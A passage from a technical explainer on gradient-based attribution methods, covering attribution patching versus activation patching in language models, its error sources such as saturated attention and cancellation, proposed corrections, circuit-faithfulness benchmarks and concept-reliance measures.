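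*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) combines trained networks with artificial images. The images show filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and the paper treats the shape as the correct map. It avoids ordinary photographs because an outline of the object is not necessarily the right answer. If a species of bird always appears in front of trees, for example, a network may be using the trees. But a network could also tell a filled circle from an empty one using only a few pixels in the middle, and a map that highlighted only those pixels would score lower despite being correct.

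In a recent example from number theory, gradient sensitivities matched a known pattern. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a network that sorts elliptic curves, a family of equations, into two classes using a list of numbers for each curve, one for each prime. Mathematicians already knew that the averages of these numbers for the two classes differ most clearly at small primes. After one pass through the training data, the network's average sensitivities looked like noise. By the seventh pass, they were concentrated at small primes and faded towards zero at large ones. The sensitivities for the two classes were also nearly mirror images, as one would expect when evidence for one class is evidence against the other.

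The signed average works here because each feature pushes the output in a fairly consistent direction. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* concludes only that the network gives weight to the region where the known signal is strongest. Shuffling the values at the small primes and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how much the network depends on those values.

In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise properties of three-dimensional shapes from long series of whole numbers, using 63,603 such series. One task was to identify shapes for which the determinant of a certain matrix is 1 or −1. To find out what the classifier had learned, they trained a second network to reproduce its logits from a list of mathematically meaningful features, then ranked those features by gradient, by shuffling (permutation importance)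 and by SHAP.

The analysis suggested that in some tasks the classifier was using the matrix's smallest eigenvalue (by absolute value) in place of the determinant. This would explain its mistakes on new shapes, since the two quantities are related but not interchangeable. But the determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, so these features are bound to be correlated, and gradients and shuffling are both least reliable when features are correlated. The scores also describe the second network, which could reproduce the classifier's logits without relying on the same quantities.

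## Gradient estimates of interventions inside language models

A network's internal activations are the inputs of its later layers, so a backward pass also gives the output's sensitivity to each of them. Researchers use these sensitivities to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. They can check the results by replacing one activation, rerunning the later layers and measuring how the output changes. This lets them measure the gradient's error directly, which is rarely possible for claims about what an image classifier "looks at".

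### Activation patching

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a good model answers "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the answer becomes "John". A convenient output to study is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Activation patching runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. It then runs the first prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt. The component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between words. The resulting change in the logit difference is the component's patching effect.

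Measuring the effect of each intervention directly takes a separate run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

### From the gradient to a patching effect

Let M(a) be the output as a function of one activation, a its original value and a′ its value on the other prompt. If M is close to linear between the two, then

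M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

For an activation with many coordinates, the dot means the same sum of products as in the earlier estimate for replacing one word with another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this estimate of patching effects in language models. It works like gradient times input, except that the baseline is the activation from the second prompt instead of zero.

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. Estimating each component's effect then takes only a subtraction and a few multiplications. Nanda estimates that this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He admits the comparison is a little unfair, because an analyst could patch whole layers first and search only the important ones.

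Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* applied the same approximation to the connections between components, again with two forward passes and one backward pass.

For example, suppose the output is 3a + b² + 4w, where w = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is an attention weight and s is the score that determines it. The table shows the results of patching a, b and s one at a time.

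| Activation | Original value | Replacement | Gradient | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| s | 6 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −1.99 |

The gradient estimate is exact for a, 20% too low for b and more than 30 times too small for s. It ranks s last, although s actually has the second-largest effect.

### Saturated attention, cancelling effects and large activations

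The error for s is the saturation problem described earlier, and attention is prone to it. For each word, an attention head compares a vector called the query with the keys of that word and the words before it, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, a small change to a query or key barely affects the weights, but a large change can shift nearly all the weight to a different word.

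Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked far too low. Their correction recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the later steps. In the example, w falls from 0.998 to 0.5, and multiplying this change by the gradient of 4 gives the correct −1.99. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

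Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute estimates. If the model in the example has 32 layers, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 leaves the estimate at 0.1. The method divides the total by 31 instead of 32, which gives 0.42. That is still too low, but it is about four times the original estimate, so the component moves up the ranking.

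They tested both corrections on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching already did better than alternatives such as patching random groups of components, and the corrections reduced the number of important components it missed. On a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the attention weights. Blocking layers corrected the estimates for a few neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated, but it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

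They count only missed components because an analyst can find any false alarms by patching the highest-ranked components. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they might have missed. The tests do not measure how close the estimated effects are in size to the actual effects.

Nanda found that the estimate worked well for the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but badly for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching the residual stream is a large change, and the normalisation step that follows makes the estimate worse. This step rescales a vector to a fixed length, so its derivative is zero for any change along the vector's own direction.

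For instance, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes both coordinates, but the derivative captures only the change in the second. Treating the vector's length as a constant during the backward pass gives the exact answer here. Kramár and colleagues calculate that this improves the estimate when the two vectors have similar lengths and point in very different directions, but usually worsens it when they are close together.

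### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they averaged the absolute errors for the five components with the largest true effects and divided by the range of the true effects. The results ran from 7% to 69%.

They also tested a correction that adds the next term of Taylor's formula:

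effect ≈ δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the small example, this corrects b exactly, from 4 to 5. But it only moves s from −0.06 to −0.24, because the curve is still almost flat at the starting point. Dividing the change into five steps and recomputing the derivatives at each gives −1.95. The table shows some of their results.

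| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

The second-order term made the Pythia IOI estimates much worse until Zhang and Wang split the change into smaller steps. On the factual prompts, nothing reduced the error much, and Integrated Gradients with ten steps also left an error of 64% for Pythia. Both methods should reproduce the patching effect exactly with enough steps, so their similarly large errors suggest that curvature isn't the main cause there. The estimates and the measured effects may have been for slightly different changes.

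Most of the nonlinearity behind the error evidently lies downstream of the patched neuron, not in its activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature of the activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting for the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

A ranking can be mostly correct even when some of the estimated effects have large errors. For IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads, and the second-order correction found all 20. One head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

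However, the correction is hard to justify given the computation it requires. It needs at least one extra backward pass for every component, and Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang also propose deciding which components need correcting with a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. But computing the score requires the same second-order term, so it saves little computation.

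### Combining estimates with a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found a correction that takes less computation. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small sample of components spanning the range of estimates, and add the sample's median error to the estimate for every component they haven't patched. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

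With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Both approaches found almost all of the ten most important neurons per layer, so ranking by gradient and patching the top few hundred is probably enough to produce a shortlist. The correction matters more for estimating the size of the smaller effects.

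Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors in gradient estimates for attention heads on some factual prompts and used them to correct the estimated average effects on new prompts, which cut the error by 75% to 79%. The same procedure increased the error by 52% for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the measured heads and prompts were not typical.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

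Researchers often want a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Accurate effects for single components do not guarantee a good circuit, because components interact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, therefore test all the selected parts together. They replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt and calculate

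faithfulness = (circuit's output − empty circuit's output) / (full model's output − empty circuit's output)

The empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit being tested, the faithfulness is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards finding parts that help the model do the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which also rewards finding parts that work against the correct answer.

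In one comparison, gradient-based attribution was among the best approaches, along with methods that learn directly which components to keep. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models in use today.

Later work has tried to improve the backward pass. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with coefficients from propagation rules that treat parts of the nonlinear steps as constants. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) substitutes RelP for the gradient in the benchmark's two best attribution methods, which requires no other changes.

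A method that works well for finding circuits can still give poor estimates for individual components. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which modifies the gradient to find more faithful circuits, and found that its estimates for individual components were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers rank the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually call its units "features", though they are not input variables.

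Gradients can also rank autoencoder units, but they may be less necessary there. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active units per token for a layer of 500 neurons, few enough to patch directly in many cases. The autoencoder's activation function adds another source of curvature. Ranking these units may also be no more useful than ranking ordinary neurons, since Mueller and colleagues found them no better for locating the variables a model uses in a task.

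### Reliance on an internal concept

A concept such as an applicant's gender may correspond to a direction in an activation rather than to any one component. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to measure how much a network's output relies on such a direction. These measures track changes in the output, whereas model reliance for input features tracks changes in the prediction error.

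Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let c be the activation's coordinate along it. The analyst can take the gradient along v, multiply that gradient by c, set c to 0 to delete the concept, or replace c with its value from another example.

Fel and colleagues start with an affine output, w · z + b, where z is the activation and w and b are fixed. The gradient along v is w · v everywhere. Deletion and gradient times activation both give c(w · v), and a swap gives w · v times the difference between the two examples' values of c. If c varies across the data, each of the four measures is zero on every input exactly when w · v = 0, so they agree on whether the output uses the concept. They can still differ in size, and at an input where c = 0, deletion and gradient times activation are both zero even if w · v is large.

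The measures can disagree when the output is nonlinear. Suppose c is always −1 or 1, and a second output is 0 below c = −0.5, rises linearly to 1 at c = 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. The table gives the size of each measure at c = 1, with −1 as the replacement value.

| Measure | Output 3c | Output that rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 0 |
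| Deletion (c set to 0) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Swap (c set to −1) | 6 | 1 |

Both gradient measures miss the concept in the second case, although the concept completely determines the output. Deletion detects it, but sets c to a value that never occurs. The swap uses only values from real examples but, like shuffling, can create unrealistic combinations.

Fel and colleagues also used these measures as penalties while training an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird appeared on a water background and every landbird on a land background. Without a penalty, the model's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Penalising reliance on the background raised it to between 93% and 97.7%.

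With the gradient penalty, the background was still readable from the activation, but the output stopped depending on it. When the penalty was on gradient times activation, the network could also reduce it by shrinking the activation c, so it largely stopped representing the background.

When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, the network moved the background information to another direction. The gradient along v can therefore be zero even when the output depends on the concept. Ordinary training doesn't reward moving information away from v, but the analyst's estimate of the direction can still be wrong.

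### What the patching effect leaves open

Even an exact patching effect depends on the replacement. In the IOI example, swapping the two names isolates the parts of the model that track who gave the bag. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name, which may depend on other components. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report little consensus on such choices. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of pitfalls in choosing which output to measure.

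The effect of a patch also depends on its direction. In the earlier example of redundancy, min(1, a + b), suppose a and b are components that are both 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching either one from the second prompt into the first changes nothing, as before, but patching either one from the first into the second raises the output from 0 to 1. The gradient estimate is exact in both cases. The results differ only because the first patch tests whether a component is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient.

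Components can also compensate for one another. GPT-2 Small has heads that copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that take over when one of these is disabled. Patching a copying head can therefore have a small effect even though that head normally contributes a lot to the output. Kramár and colleagues note that measuring only a component's direct effect on the output avoids this problem but misses components that affect the output only through later components.

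Nanda noticed that attribution patching tends to give backup heads large scores even when their true patching effects are small, because these heads respond in a strongly nonlinear way. The scores are wrong as estimates of those effects, but they can suggest which heads to patch together.
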